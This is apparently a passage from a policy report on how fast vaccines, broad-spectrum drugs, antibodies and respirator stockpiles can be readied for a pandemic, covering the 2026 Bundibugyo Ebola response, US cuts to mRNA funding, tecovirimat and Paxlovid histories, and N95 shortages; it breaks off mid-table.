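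The first vaccine against Bundibugyo Ebola had entered human trials by 23 July, according to Gavi's *The world’s first Bundibugyo Ebola vaccine has entered human trials*. On 4 August, Moderna said it had begun testing an mRNA vaccine on people, according to ABC News' *Moderna begins Phase 1 clinical trial of Ebola vaccine* (2026). An efficacy trial called Tumaini started in the DRC in October, at first with Ervebo. It began testing the first vaccine designed for Bundibugyo on 30 November, according to CEPI's *First vaccine designed for Bundibugyo ebolavirus begins efficacy testing in DRC* (2026). That vaccine, from the University of Oxford and the Serum Institute of India, uses a harmless virus instead of mRNA to deliver the instructions. By 30 November, the DRC had confirmed more than 12,100 cases and nearly 6,000 deaths.

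The hundredth day fell between 9 August and 8 September, depending on which day in May the count starts. Companies had only just begun the first safety trials by then. The Oxford vaccine reached its efficacy trial after 183 to 213 days, about the same as the 198 days that the COVID-19 vaccines took in 2020.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the 2026 response, which had far less money than Operation Warp Speed. Tumaini also has to recruit people who have been exposed to Ebola patients, whereas the COVID-19 trials could recruit from the general public. But scientists began the 2026 response with an advantage, because they had known about the Bundibugyo virus since 2007 and had a working vaccine against a related virus.

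Designing the vaccine did not hold up the response. The vaccine that entered human trials by 23 July was presumably Oxford's. If so, about 130 days passed between its first human trial and its efficacy trial, compared with 133 days for the COVID-19 vaccines. If somebody had paid for a first human trial of a Bundibugyo vaccine and a small stock of doses before the outbreak, the efficacy trial could perhaps have started up to four months earlier.

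Such a trial is not very expensive by the standards of pandemic spending. CEPI has committed up to $58.5 million to Moderna's Bundibugyo vaccine for research, clinical testing and manufacturing, according to allAfrica's *Uganda Launches Africa's First MMA Ebola Vaccine Trial Amid Outbreak* (2026). At that price, one candidate for each of 13 virus families would cost about $760 million. Some would fail and need replacing, which would raise the total. The time is harder to reduce than the cost. Moderna's trial in Uganda follows about 224 volunteers for around twelve months after vaccination, though the first results on immune responses should come much sooner.

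### Building or reserving a factory

Operation Warp Speed showed that a government can pay for production before a vaccine is shown to work, but this increases supply quickly only if suitable factories already exist. The quickest documented route is to convert an existing factory. In September 2020, BioNTech announced that it would buy a Novartis plant in Marburg, Germany, which already made biological drugs and came with experienced staff. BioNTech produced its first batch of mRNA there in February 2021, about five months later, and planned to make up to 750 million doses a year.

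Building a new plant takes much longer. Britain signed its agreement with Moderna in December 2022, and the company opened its plant at Harwell 33 months later, in September 2025. Canada announced an agreement in principle in August 2021, and Moderna's plant at Laval in Quebec began producing vaccines about four years later, in 2025. The Secretariat gives their capacities as up to 250 million and 100 million doses a year respectively. It also reports that a Vietnamese company is investing an initial $77 million in a plant for 200 million doses a year. That figure is one of the few published construction costs, but it may not cover the whole project, and vaccine plants using different technologies are hard to compare.

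Governments can also reserve capacity in factories they don't own. Under EU FAB, the European Commission pays manufacturers to keep capacity ready for an emergency. The Secretariat puts this capacity at up to 325 million doses, and the Commission budgeted €160 million a year, or about €0.50 a year for each dose it could order, not including the cost of the doses themselves. Although the factories already existed, the Commission took a little over a year from inviting bids to sign the contracts, in mid-2023.

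A factory reserved for emergencies needs a routine product, such as a seasonal flu vaccine, that it can stop making in a crisis. The Secretariat warns that without routine production, a factory cannot keep its workforce, equipment or regulatory approval ready. Sanofi has built plants in France and Singapore that can switch between products in under two weeks, compared with months in a conventional plant.

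Even a large plant takes months to supply a country. Giving two doses to each of Britain's roughly 69 million people would require about 138 million doses. At 250 million doses a year, the Harwell plant would need 201 days to make them. If production started on day 30 of an outbreak and regulators authorised the vaccine on day 100, about 48 million doses would be ready by then, enough for 24 million people. The plant would finish the last doses around day 231. This assumes that it runs at full capacity from the first day, that no batches fail and that Britain exports nothing.

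Feldman and Feldman (2025), in *The U.S. Cannot Prevent Every AI Biothreat*, propose a network of such factories for the United States, with standby contracts, stocks of ingredients and regular exercises covering everything from design to distribution. They argue that the government has to lead because companies rarely build for emergencies that may never come. They focus mainly on antibodies and other treatments designed with AI, but the same reasoning applies to vaccines. They want the country to be able to design a countermeasure in days and manufacture it in weeks. mRNA vaccines could already be designed that quickly in 2020, but fast design and manufacturing would not have removed the months of trials in between.

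### The American cancellations

The American government, by contrast, has withdrawn some of its funding for mRNA vaccines. The Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA), part of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), pays companies to develop vaccines and drugs that have little commercial market. In May 2025 HHS revoked a contract worth nearly $600 million for Moderna to develop a bird flu vaccine, according to The Cancer Letter's *HHS halts nearly $500M in mRNA-related vaccine contracts*.

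On 5 August 2025 HHS announced that BARDA would wind down its mRNA vaccine development, affecting 22 projects worth nearly $500 million. BARDA ended some contracts, removed the mRNA work from others and turned down proposals from companies including Pfizer and Sanofi. It let a few late-stage contracts finish but would start no new mRNA projects. HHS said its other uses of mRNA technology would continue.

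The $500 million probably overstates the lost spending. The Secretariat thinks it reflects the maximum potential value of the contracts, and HHS's list includes proposals that BARDA had never funded. Accounts also differ on whether HHS cancelled Moderna's work with the University of Texas Medical Branch on a bird flu vaccine. Bloomberg Law's *HHS Cancels mRNA Vaccine Projects Worth About $500 Million* (2025) lists the contract as cancelled, but the HHS statement, as revised two days later, describes the collaboration as restructured.

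Health secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. said the data showed that mRNA vaccines "fail to protect effectively against upper respiratory infections like COVID and flu". HHS would move the money to what he called safer, broader vaccines that keep working as viruses mutate, including vaccines made from whole viruses.

*mRNA vaccines hold promise for many diseases* (Rosen) reports that scientists called the government's claims about safety and efficacy factually incorrect. AJMC (2025) quotes Paul Offit of the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia, who called the vaccines "remarkably safe and effective" and said the cuts could leave the country vulnerable in a future pandemic. The vaccine scientist Peter Hotez acknowledged that every technology has trade-offs but considered mRNA critical in a pandemic. Jerome Adams, surgeon general in Trump's first term, said the decision would cost lives, according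 to BioPharm International (2025).

Kennedy is partly right about infection. Protection against catching COVID-19 faded within months, particularly as new variants spread, although protection against severe illness lasted longer. But other injected vaccines against respiratory viruses have a similar weakness, so this is a poor reason to single out mRNA. His claim about flu was already doubtful when he made it, because Moderna had reported in June 2025 that its mRNA vaccine led to about 27% fewer flu cases than a standard one in a trial of about 40,000 adults aged 50 and over.

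A better argument for whole-virus vaccines is that they were not far behind mRNA vaccines in 2020. Chinese companies began testing theirs on people in April, about a month after Moderna, and China gave the first of them general approval on 30 December. Trials take most of the time, so saving some weeks on design makes less difference than one might expect. However, the Chinese vaccines were generally less effective in trials, and their makers had to grow large amounts of live virus in secure facilities before killing it. The need to grow live virus would be a serious disadvantage with an unfamiliar and dangerous pathogen.

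### The position in late 2026

mRNA vaccines have done better since BARDA's decision than it suggested they would. A federal vaccine panel backed Moderna's seasonal flu vaccine in June 2026 (CIDRAP, *Moderna’s mRNA flu vaccine gets thumbs up from federal vaccine panel*). The FDA, which is part of HHS, approved it in August under the name mFlusiva. It is the first approved mRNA vaccine against seasonal flu, according to Sandle's *Q&A* (2026).

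An annual mRNA flu vaccine can keep a factory working between pandemics, and it gives regulators regular practice at reviewing a new sequence in a familiar vaccine. How much production it supports depends on sales, and Pecci (2026), in *FDA nod is just the first hurdle*, warns that public scepticism about mRNA and the timing of strain selection could limit the vaccine's impact. Health authorities choose each season's strains months ahead to suit slower manufacturers, so a company that could wait for better information gains little from its speed.

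Development of Moderna's bird flu vaccine also continued after HHS revoked its contract. In December 2025 CEPI agreed to provide up to $54 million for a late-stage trial, less than a tenth of the funding HHS had withdrawn.

BARDA still appears to be avoiding mRNA for infectious diseases. In October 2026 it awarded $36 million, which could rise to $99 million, for another Bundibugyo vaccine, according to its non-profit developer, IAVI (2026). Like Ervebo, that vaccine uses a modified live virus. CEPI is paying for the mRNA candidate.

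Other parts of the government are more supportive of mRNA. NIH is preparing a national partnership on personalised cancer vaccines, most of which use mRNA, according to Asianet Newsable's *BNTX, NVAX, MRNA Lead Vaccine Rally*. This should help to preserve expertise and investment. But each cancer vaccine is made for a single patient, so the factories that make them are probably of limited use for producing hundreds of millions of identical doses.

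Reliance on the United States remains a weakness. The Secretariat reports that the country accounts for 72% of the mRNA candidates in clinical trials. CEPI can rescue individual projects, but it would struggle to replace BARDA, which increased its spending on vaccine research by $382 million in 2024.

### Preparation within twelve months

A government that had the money could make real progress on several of these preparations within a year:

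- **Trial and regulatory templates.** Regulators and researchers can agree protocols and standards of evidence without building anything. Training enough staff to use them would take longer.
- **Existing factories.** Europe needed a little over a year to reserve capacity, and another government could copy its contracts. If a suitable plant is for sale, a company might convert it in about five months.
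- **Ingredients.** Manufacturers can buy reserves of lipids and enzymes in advance, though these expire and somebody has to replace them.
- **Prototype vaccines.** Moderna began its Bundibugyo trial about two to three months after the outbreak started, so a company could begin first trials for several virus families within a year and have early results from some of them.

With a three-month release delay, defenders would have seven to ten months. That would be enough time to convert a plant or start prototype trials, but only if the money were available at the start. It would not be enough to build a new factory or to develop and test prototypes for every important virus family.

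Without such spending, a release delay does not shorten response time. Suppose a vaccine would take 326 days from the published sequence, as in 2020. If a developer holds back a model for six months and nobody prepares, an attack that depends on the model may come six months later, but the vaccine will still take 326 days. If a government uses those six months and the open-weight lag to develop a prototype that makes most of the early trials unnecessary, the response might take about 200 days. The shorter response would also benefit everyone in a natural outbreak.

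A government may not use extra time this way. Between May and August 2025, while AI developers were warning about biological misuse, the United States cancelled its largest contract for a pandemic flu vaccine and decided that BARDA would start no new mRNA projects. Delaying model releases during those months would have given the country more time to prepare, but its government was cutting its preparations.

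## Developing broad-spectrum drugs, antibodies and vaccines

Scientists can't finish an mRNA vaccine against a new virus until they have its sequence. But a broad-spectrum countermeasure works against many related pathogens, so a government can test, buy and store it before an outbreak and respond very quickly when one starts. The US Strategic National Stockpile could deliver medicines to any state within 12 hours, according to HHS's *BARDA supports first Project BioShield contract for smallpox drug* (2011). But the drug in that announcement, tecovirimat, took about eleven years to reach the stockpile.

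### Why breadth is difficult

A drug works across a virus family only if it attacks something the whole family shares. Coronaviruses, for example, need an enzyme called the main protease to cut their proteins into working parts. The versions in the viruses that cause SARS and COVID-19 are about 96% alike, according to *The Design, Synthesis and Mechanism of Action of Paxlovid*, so a drug that blocks one will often block the other. Most antibodies bind to proteins on the virus's surface, which tend to change faster because variants that existing immunity doesn't recognise spread more easily. Even a very broad drug usually works against only one family, and a coronavirus protease drug does nothing against influenza.

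Safety is a problem if healthy people are to take a drug as a precaution. In the main safety trial of the smallpox drug tecovirimat, 359 healthy adults took it. If a serious side effect affected one person in 1,000, the chance of seeing it at least once in a group of that size would be 1 − 0.999^359, or about 30%. If ten million people took the drug, it would seriously harm about 10,000 of them. A patient who already had smallpox, which killed about a third of those who fell ill, would accept that risk.

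Viruses can also become resistant to drugs. Li, Pan and Zhang (2025), in *Tecovirimat*, report mpox viruses resistant to that drug, which lost more of its activity in patients with weak immune systems who took it for a long time. Resistance has been more widespread in influenza. Many countries stockpiled the flu drug oseltamivir, and by the winter of 2008–09 nearly all of one common seasonal strain in the United States had become resistant to it. Stockpiling a second drug that works differently reduces this danger, but somebody has to develop and pay for both.

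### Proof of efficacy without patients

Regulators normally want to see that a drug helps people who have the disease. Nobody has had smallpox since the late 1970s, and infecting volunteers would be unethical. In May 2002 FDA therefore introduced the Animal Rule, which lets it approve some products on the basis of animal studies. According to FDA's *Animal Rule Information*, four conditions apply:

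- Scientists understand reasonably well how the disease does its damage and how the product prevents it.
- The product works in more than one animal species, or in a single species that predicts the human response well enough.
- The studies measure something that matters to patients, usually survival.
- The data allow researchers to choose an effective human dose.

The company must still test the product's safety in people. The rule covers only serious conditions caused by chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear agents, and only products that FDA cannot approve in another way. If an outbreak later makes a study in patients possible, the company must run one.

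The FDA lists 19 approvals under the rule, fewer than one a year. Many were new uses for existing drugs, such as the antibiotic ciprofloxacin for plague. Two were antibodies against inhaled anthrax, approved in 2012 and 2016. Only three of the 19 were for a viral disease, smallpox in each case.

The Animal Rule is little help with a virus nobody has seen, because researchers cannot choose a suitable animal or show how the disease works. A company can get a product approved for a known virus, and doctors can try it against a new, related virus in an emergency, but they will learn whether it works only during the outbreak.

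### Tecovirimat

The history of tecovirimat, sold as TPOXX, shows how long it takes to develop a drug that has no predecessor. Most of the dates come from *The development and approval of tecoviromat (TPOXX®), the first antiviral against smallpox*, by Merchlinsky, Albright and colleagues.

| Date | Step | Years since the search began |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2002 | A US government institute starts a search that screens over 300,000 compounds | 0 |
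| May 2011 | BARDA signs a $433 million contract for final development and 1.7 million courses | 9 |
| December 2011 | FDA's advisers recommend animal diseases that can stand in for smallpox | nearly 10 |
| Early 2013 | The first courses reach the stockpile | 11 |
| September 2017 | The manufacturer, SIGA, completes delivery of two million courses | over 15 |
| July 2018 | FDA approves the capsules | over 16 |
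| May 2022 | FDA approves an injectable version | 20 |

Merchlinsky and colleagues date the BARDA contract to 2009, but the government announced it in May 2011.

Finding the compound was a small part of the work. SIGA also had to learn to make it reliably in large quantities, and for years nobody knew which animal studies FDA would accept. Only two laboratories in the world may hold the smallpox virus, and the virus does not make monkeys ill in the way it typically does humans, so the researchers eventually used related viruses in monkeys and rabbits. Congress created BARDA only in 2007, so for the first five years no agency was dedicated to bringing such a drug through the final stages of development.

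The US government bought tecovirimat before the FDA approved it. US rules allow a product into the stockpile once there is enough evidence to use it in a declared emergency, and tecovirimat reached that point more than five years before approval. SIGA then delivered about 590,000 courses in five months, according to Pharmaceutical Processing World's *Siga Qualifies for $79M Smallpox Drug Payment* (2013). The 2011 contract works out to about $255 for each of its 1.7 million courses, including development work.

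Mpox is a relative of smallpox, so the international mpox outbreak of 2022 let researchers run large trials of tecovirimat in infected people. In a trial of 412 people, 83% of those on the drug and 84% of those on a placebo had recovered by day 29, according to CIDRAP's *Tpoxx doesn’t improve on placebo in achieving key mpox outcomes*. In March 2026 the European Union's medicines regulator, EMA, reviewed this and three other placebo-controlled trials. None showed that the drug healed patients faster, and EMA recommended that doctors stop using it for mpox.

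EMA kept the authorisation for smallpox, partly because patients in the trials may have started treatment too late. In one set of monkey studies, 83% of the animals survived when treatment began four days after infection and 50% when it began after six, while all the untreated animals died. The patients started treatment an average of six to nine days after their symptoms began. That explanation is plausible, but it would mean that the United States has stockpiled more than two million courses of a drug that may help only people whom doctors find and treat very early. Nobody can test this on smallpox patients.

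### Paxlovid

Pfizer developed nirmatrelvir, the main ingredient of the COVID-19 treatment Paxlovid, much faster. Its chemists first made the molecule on 22 July 2020, according to *How to Scale Up a Lifesaving Molecule in a Matter of Months* (Halford, 2023). The FDA authorised Paxlovid for emergency use 17 months later, on 22 December 2021.

The 17 months do not include the earlier work. In 2003 Pfizer designed a compound to block the main protease of the SARS virus. According to *Potential Resistance of SARS-CoV-2 Main Protease (Mpro) against Protease Inhibitors*, it was active against coronaviruses from three groups but never reached the market because health authorities brought SARS under control. Pfizer returned to the compound when COVID-19 appeared, and an intravenous version entered a first safety trial in 2020, according to *A critical overview of current progress for COVID-19*.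 Hardly any of the compound reached the blood when people swallowed it, so the chemists redesigned it to work as a pill.

Manufacturing also drew on old projects. Allais, Connor and colleagues (2023), in *Development of the Commercial Manufacturing Process for Nirmatrelvir in 17 Months*, explain that one of the three main ingredients had been part of a hepatitis C drug withdrawn in 2015 and that Pfizer had used another in earlier drug candidates. Suppliers could therefore start quickly. Pfizer also bought materials and expanded production before it knew whether the drug worked, a financial risk that Allais and colleagues say no ordinary drug programme could justify. Its chemists took an improved manufacturing route from the laboratory to the commercial plant in 13 weeks, a step that usually takes several quarters to over a year.

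Pfizer's main efficacy trial began in July 2021. In November the company reported that the drug reduced hospital admissions and deaths by 89% in high-risk, unvaccinated people who started it within three days of their first symptoms. The drug was authorised 711 days after the virus's sequence was published, and about 550 of those days passed before the trial began.

Earlier preparation could have shortened that 550-day period. After 2003, a funder could have paid to turn the SARS compound into a pill, test its safety and work out how to manufacture it. An efficacy trial could then perhaps have begun in the spring of 2020, with authorisation that autumn, a year or more earlier than actually happened. The preparation would have taken several years, though, and between 2004 and 2019 it would have looked like spending on a disease that had disappeared.

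### An antibody that reached patients in months

Antibodies can be faster still, because developers can start from ones that patients' bodies have already made. In late February 2020 the Canadian company AbCellera received a blood sample from one of the first Americans to recover from COVID-19 and searched it for antibodies against the virus. Its partner Eli Lilly began giving one of them, bamlanivimab, to patients around the start of June. The FDA authorised it on 9 November, about eight and a half months after the sample arrived and a month before it authorised a vaccine. The US government had already ordered 300,000 doses at $1,250 each.

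Bamlanivimab was useful on its own for about five months. New variants had changed the part of the virus it recognised, so the government stopped distributing it alone in March 2021, and FDA revoked its authorisation for use alone in April. Lilly had paired it with a second antibody, but the Omicron variant escaped both. In January 2022, FDA restricted the combination to patients whose variant was likely to be susceptible, which excluded almost everyone because Omicron was dominant.

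Another antibody, sotrovimab, came closer to being broad-spectrum. Scientists developed it from an antibody found in a survivor of the 2003 SARS outbreak. It worked against both the SARS virus and the virus that causes COVID-19, which suggested that it bound to a part that could not easily change. The FDA authorised it in May 2021, and it remained useful against the first form of Omicron, but the agency withdrew the authorisation across the United States in April 2022, after a later form had taken over. An antibody's success against two known viruses is therefore only weak evidence that it will work against the next one. For a stockpile, antibodies make most sense against targets that change little, or as mixtures of several that bind in different places.

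### Universal vaccines and antiviral research in 2026

Researchers have wanted a universal flu vaccine for decades. In 2018, NIH set a target of a vaccine that prevents at least 75% of illness, covers both main groups of influenza A and lasts at least a year. No vaccine on the market meets that target. The candidate that got furthest, BiondVax's M-001, failed its phase 3 trial (the large final test before approval) in 2020. The trial included more than 12,000 people aged 50 and over.

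In May 2025 HHS and NIH announced a universal vaccine platform called Generation Gold Standard, with a reported budget of $500 million. It uses chemically inactivated whole viruses, the approach Kennedy preferred when BARDA stopped its mRNA projects that summer. Trials of universal flu vaccines were planned for 2026 and approval for 2029. NIH had already begun a phase 1 safety trial of one candidate, BPL-1357, in 2022.

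Three years from first trials to approval would be quick for any vaccine, and a universal flu vaccine is harder to test than most. A trial in one winter can show protection only against the strains circulating that winter. Researchers would need results from several seasons to show that the vaccine is universal, and they could still only infer protection against a pandemic strain from laboratory tests. The government might meet its 2029 date with a good flu vaccine but still be uncertain how many strains it protects against.

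Broad coronavirus vaccines are at an earlier stage. The US Army began a phase 1 trial of one in 2021. CEPI started a $200 million programme the same year and has since used it to support candidates against the group that includes both SARS viruses. Five years later, no broad coronavirus vaccine has been licensed.

The most advanced broad protection against flu may be a long-acting drug rather than a vaccine. Cidara's CD388 links several copies of a flu drug to part of an antibody, so one injection lasts for months. In a trial of about 5,000 adults, with results released in June 2025, the highest dose reduced flu illness by 76% over 24 weeks. A phase 3 trial began that September. The drug avoids one of the main problems of flu vaccines because it does not depend on the immune system recognising a particular strain, but a flu virus could still become resistant to it.

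Public funding for new antivirals has shrunk. In May 2022 NIH committed about $577 million to nine research centres to find drugs against several virus families with pandemic potential. It ended their funding in March 2025, less than three years later, on the grounds that the COVID-19 pandemic was over. The centres had little chance of finishing a drug in that time, since tecovirimat took nine years to get from its first screening to a development contract. Laboratories can publish or hand over what they found, but a promising compound without a sponsor may go undeveloped, as Pfizer's did after 2003.

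### How much of the path AI can shorten

AI models can propose molecules, predict how they bind to a target and discard weak candidates before anyone makes them. The effect on the total time depends on how much of it design takes up. If design takes a share *d* of the path and AI makes it *k* times faster, the total falls by

*d* × (1 − 1/*k*).

For nirmatrelvir, discovery took 193 of the 711 days, from the publication of the virus's sequence to the first synthesis of the molecule, so *d* was 27%. Making discovery ten times faster would have saved about 174 days and left 537. Researchers had published tecovirimat's antiviral effect by 2005, so discovery took around three of its 16 years, and making it ten times faster would have left nearly 14 years.

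Clinical results so far fit this pattern. Rentosertib, a drug for a lung-scarring disease, is among the best tests because Insilico Medicine used AI both to find the target and to design the molecule. The company reports that it had a candidate about 18 months after starting work in 2019, but the phase 2a results didn't appear until June 2025, about six years after the start. Lung capacity rose by an average of 98 millilitres in patients on the highest dose and fell by an average of 20 millilitres in those on a placebo. The trial had only 71 participants and lasted 12 weeks, so a larger trial still has to confirm the benefit.

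Zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill that Nimbus designed with Schrödinger's computational methods, has gone further. Takeda announced in December 2025 that the drug had succeeded in two phase 3 trials, which had started about two years earlier. Software helped to produce a good molecule, but doctors still had to treat patients and wait for the results. Recursion, another company known for AI, stopped developing its drug REC-994 in May 2025 because longer follow-up did not confirm the early signs of benefit.

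AI could also save time by reducing failures. Jayatunga and colleagues found in 2024 that 80–90% of AI-discovered molecules had passed phase 1, well above the usual rate. Only about 40% had passed phase 2, where researchers first learn whether a drug helps patients, which is close to the historical average. The sample was small, and none of this evidence concerns a drug for a new pandemic virus.

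Feldman and Feldman are optimistic about AI-designed treatments but say design alone is not enough. A treatment must bind to its target, be safe and be possible to manufacture, and most AI-generated candidates fail at least one of these requirements. Data on toxicity and on which drugs failed in people could improve the models, but they are scattered or belong to companies. Feldman and Feldman propose shared datasets and a faster regulatory route that would allow limited use of a treatment while safety monitoring continues. A regulator could prepare such a route within a year or so, and it would shorten the regulatory stage, which better models cannot do.

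### Buying an old product or creating a new one

The time a government needs depends mostly on whether the product already exists.

| Task | Example | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Buy more of an approved drug | Tecovirimat capsules ordered in July 2023 | Delivery due within 6 months |
| Package more of an approved vaccine | Freeze-dried Jynneos, ordered in 2025 | Delivery planned for the following year |
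| Finish developing a known compound and start stockpiling it | Tecovirimat, from the 2011 contract | Nearly 2 years |
| Make an antibody against a new virus | Bamlanivimab | 8–9 months, in a pandemic |
| Turn an old compound into a new drug | Nirmatrelvir | 17 months from first synthesis, in a pandemic |
| Create the first drug for a disease | Tecovirimat | 11 years to the stockpile, 16 to approval |

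The first row covers $113 million worth of Tpoxx capsules and comes from Deswal's *SIGA scores HHS contract for smallpox vaccine Tpoxx worth $113m* (2024). The order for Jynneos, which protects against smallpox and mpox, partly pays for converting bulk vaccine into a form that is easier to store, according to Pharmaceutical Technology's *US government exercises $144m option for smallpox/mpox vaccine contract* (2025).

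A three-month release delay gives defenders seven to ten months in total, enough to receive more tecovirimat if a contract is in place. Both orders used options that the government had negotiated years earlier. Without such a contract, buying more can be slow. In August 2026 SIGA was still waiting for a delayed government tender, according to *SIGA Technologies* by the investment research firm Edison Group. More stock helps only against diseases that already have a treatment, and the United States already holds a large supply for smallpox.

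A twelve-month delay gives 16 to 19 months, which looks like enough time to develop another drug like nirmatrelvir, except that proving it works would require a large outbreak. Pfizer, Lilly and the vaccine makers all needed one to prove that their products worked, and there would hopefully be none during a release delay. Without an outbreak, a developer could still make a pill from a neglected compound, run the first safety trial and work out how to manufacture it. Nirmatrelvir took about seven months to get from first synthesis to first human trial, with Pfizer's full resources behind it. If governments funded several such projects at the start of a delay, one or two might be ready for efficacy trials when the next virus appeared, though those trials would still take months.

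## Stockpiling respirators and other protective equipment

A respirator only has to stop particles in the air, so unlike a drug or vaccine, it doesn't have to match the disease. It can protect people from a new airborne disease before anyone has identified the cause. Governments can buy respirators years in advance, and respirators don't need a new clinical trial for each new disease. Even so, the United States entered 2020 with little more than a day's supply in its national stockpile, and the country's leading manufacturer needed most of that year to quadruple production.

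### How respirators work

A respirator seals against the face, so the wearer breathes through a filter. The most common type in the United States, the N95, is a disposable mask whose material stops at least 95% of airborne particles. An elastomeric respirator is a reusable rubber or silicone mask with replaceable filters, the best of which stop at least 99.97%. A surgical mask fits loosely, so a lot of air goes around it.

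Filters work against unknown pathogens because they catch particles whatever they contain. An airborne virus that has become resistant to a drug still has to reach the lungs in a droplet or particle that a filter can stop. *The Four Pillars*, a LessWrong post on defences against engineered pathogens, argues that the airways are the most important route to protect. People can sterilise water, food and surfaces, but they can't stop breathing. Respirators do little against diseases that spread in other ways, such as through insect bites.

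A respirator's seal often matters more than its filter. If 1% of particles get through the filter and 9% leak in around the edge, the wearer inhales about 10% of them. A perfect filter would reduce that only to 9%, while halving the leak would reduce it to 5.5%. Specialists express this as a protection factor, which is 10 for someone who inhales 10% of the particles and 100 for someone who inhales 1%. *The Major Role of Reusable Respirators in Increasing Respiratory Protection* (Walker, Straus and colleagues, 2024) reports on a meeting where experts heard that elastomeric respirators protect better mainly because they leak less.

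| | Disposable N95 | Elastomeric respirator |
|---|---|---|
| Protection factor | 10–100 | 100–1,000 or more |
| Price | $0.50–1 | $20–40 |
| Use | A day, or a few days with care | Thousands of shifts, with new filters |
| Shelf life | 5 years | 10 years for the mask, 5 for the filters |
| Fit | At least 10–15% of health workers cannot get a good fit from available models | Easier to fit, though not over a beard |

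The protection factors come from *The Four Pillars*, and most of the other figures come from the Federation of American Scientists' *Protecting U.S. Critical Infrastructure with Resilience Caches of Reusable Respirators*. The share of health workers whom N95s do not fit comes from the Canadian Society of Otolaryngology's position paper on surgery during COVID-19. American workplace rules use a more cautious protection factor of 10 for both types, which is the level an employer can expect for nearly all trained and fitted workers.

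Respirators can also protect the people around the wearer. If two people wear masks with a protection factor of 100 that filter air in both directions, each inhales 1/100 × 1/100, or one ten-thousandth, of the particles the other breathes out. Many older elastomeric models release exhaled air unfiltered, so a government would have to buy newer ones to get this benefit. The extra protection could be decisive in an extreme pandemic. ALLFED's *Developing contingency plans to protect vital sectors in extreme pandemics* (2025) cites an analysis in which N95s would not keep indoor workers safe from a virus as transmissible as measles and as deadly as the 1918 flu.

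### The shortage of 2020

In February 2020 the US Strategic National Stockpile held 12 million unexpired N95 respirators. Officials had estimated that the country would need 3.5 billion in a severe outbreak, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Much-needed supplies for responding to COVID-19 remain limited*. A fact sheet from the House Energy and Commerce Committee (2020) puts the stock at about 1% of the need, but that includes 30 million surgical masks. The N95s alone were 0.3% of the need, or about 30 hours' supply if the country used 3.5 billion in a year. By 8 April the government was sending out its last protective equipment, according to *U.S. federal stockpile of medical protective gear is almost empty* (Biesecker, 2020).

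Officials had not replenished the stockpile's N95s since the 2009 flu pandemic. Their budget was about $600 million a year, and they gave priority to lifesaving drugs and equipment, according to The Fiscal Times' *Number of the Day* (2020). The stockpile was mainly for products that were not sold commercially, and Walker and colleagues say that it bought protective equipment only when Congress provided supplemental money. At $0.50 to $1 each, 3.5 billion N95s would have cost $1.75–3.5 billion. Replacing them every five years would have cost an average of $350–700 million a year, more than half the stockpile's budget even at the lower price.

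Manufacturers therefore had to make the masks during the pandemic. Statements by 3M, the leading American producer, and the Star Tribune's *3M says it's on track with N95 production goals* give the company's monthly US output.

| 2020 | N95s a month | Compared with January |
|---|---|---|
| January | 22 million | – |
| March | 35 million | 1.6 times |
| Summer | over 50 million | 2.3 times |
| Autumn (forecast) | 95 million | 4.3 times |

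3M later confirmed that it had reached 95 million masks a month. The first increase was quick, probably because 3M could run existing machines harder. Further increases required new production lines. In May, 3M (2020) announced two government contracts to add 39 million masks a month. Its own investment was to add another 22 million. 3M expanded its plant in Aberdeen, South Dakota, and hired hundreds of people there. The plant made a billion respirators in 20 months, which 3M says would otherwise have taken about four years.

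Filter material was a major bottleneck. N95s use melt-blown polypropylene, a fabric of very fine plastic fibres, and a new machine to make it could take six months or more to build and install. Mask factories could not produce more N95s without more of this fabric. A manufacturer cited by AIHA (2023), an association of workplace health specialists, said that companies relying on just-in-time deliveries had no large reserves, and that expanding production took many more workers and much more raw material.

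Modest sums could speed up production. One federal contract listed by ASPR, the government's health preparedness office, provided about $200 million to increase output by 26 million N95s a month. But even at 95 million a month, 3M would have needed about three years to make 3.5 billion.

### A larger stockpile with ageing masks

The government refilled the stockpile with emergency funds. By October 2020 it had eight times as many N95s as before the pandemic, according to HHS's *Building a More Resilient Strategic National Stockpile*. By January 2023 it had 531 million, 42 times the pre-pandemic number, even after giving the public more than 282 million (HHS, 2023). Other equipment took longer. In October 2024 the government was still ordering about 250 million medical gowns for $350 million. *$350 million invested in medical gowns for Strategic National Stockpile* (Danford, 2024) describes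 this order as among the final steps in replenishing protective equipment.

The stock of N95s is large compared with 2020, but if 50 million essential workers each used one a day in a pandemic, 531 million would last less than 11 days. Many of the masks are probably also past their five-year shelf life, because those made in 2020 and 2021 would have reached it in 2025 and 2026. HHS does not seem to have published a newer count, so it is unclear how many it has replaced. In one pandemic contract listed by ASPR, the government paid $20.1 million for 38 million N95s, or about 53 cents each. Replacing all 531 million at that price would cost about $280 million, more than a quarter of the whole stockpile's $1 billion budget for fiscal year 2026.

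Protective equipment has since become less of a federal priority. ASPR's *Preparedness Starts with Ready Jurisdictions* (2026) says that the national stockpile concentrates on specialised products, many of them hard to buy commercially. ASPR's *Jurisdictional Stockpile Program* encourages states and other local authorities to store ordinary supplies themselves and offers them guidance, planning tools and exercises. ASPR (2026) acknowledged in July that the stockpile's budget had not kept pace with its requirements. Federal health agencies want $53.5 billion for emergency preparedness over three years but would get $20 billion if funding stayed flat, according to CIDRAP's *Federal health agencies say they need a big funding bump*.

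American factories are in a better position than in 2020. Members of the American Medical Manufacturers Association (AMMA), a trade group, can make about 435 million N95s a year and could raise this to 1.5 billion in an emergency, according to AMMA's *New York Hands Out Chinese Masks During Wildfire Smoke Emergency* (2026). These are the industry's own figures, and nobody has tested the emergency rate. Keeping the factories open is difficult. A speaker told the National Academies that cheap Chinese masks flooded the market after 2020 and American companies couldn't compete on price. AMMA says the capacity exists but governments have not committed to using it.

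### What six months of protection would cost

The size of a stockpile depends first on who counts as essential. *The Four Pillars* cites studies suggesting that 12 to 45 million protected workers could keep American infrastructure running while everyone else stayed at home. The Federation of American Scientists uses a figure of about 50 million. In *Estimated N95 Respirator Needs for Nonhealthcare Essential Workers in the United States*, Fechter-Leggett, Fedan and colleagues count 85 million outside healthcare alone, but they include teachers, clergy and all kinds of shop staff.

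Buying one elastomeric respirator for each of 50 million workers would cost $1–2 billion. One set of filters can last six months, but storing a spare set for each worker would be sensible and would add $500 million, assuming $10 per set. The cost of disposable masks depends on how long people wear each one. Fechter-Leggett and colleagues model one, two and five N95s per worker per week. Over 26 weeks, those rates give the following totals.

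| Six months' supply for 50 million workers | Quantity | First purchase | Cost over ten years |
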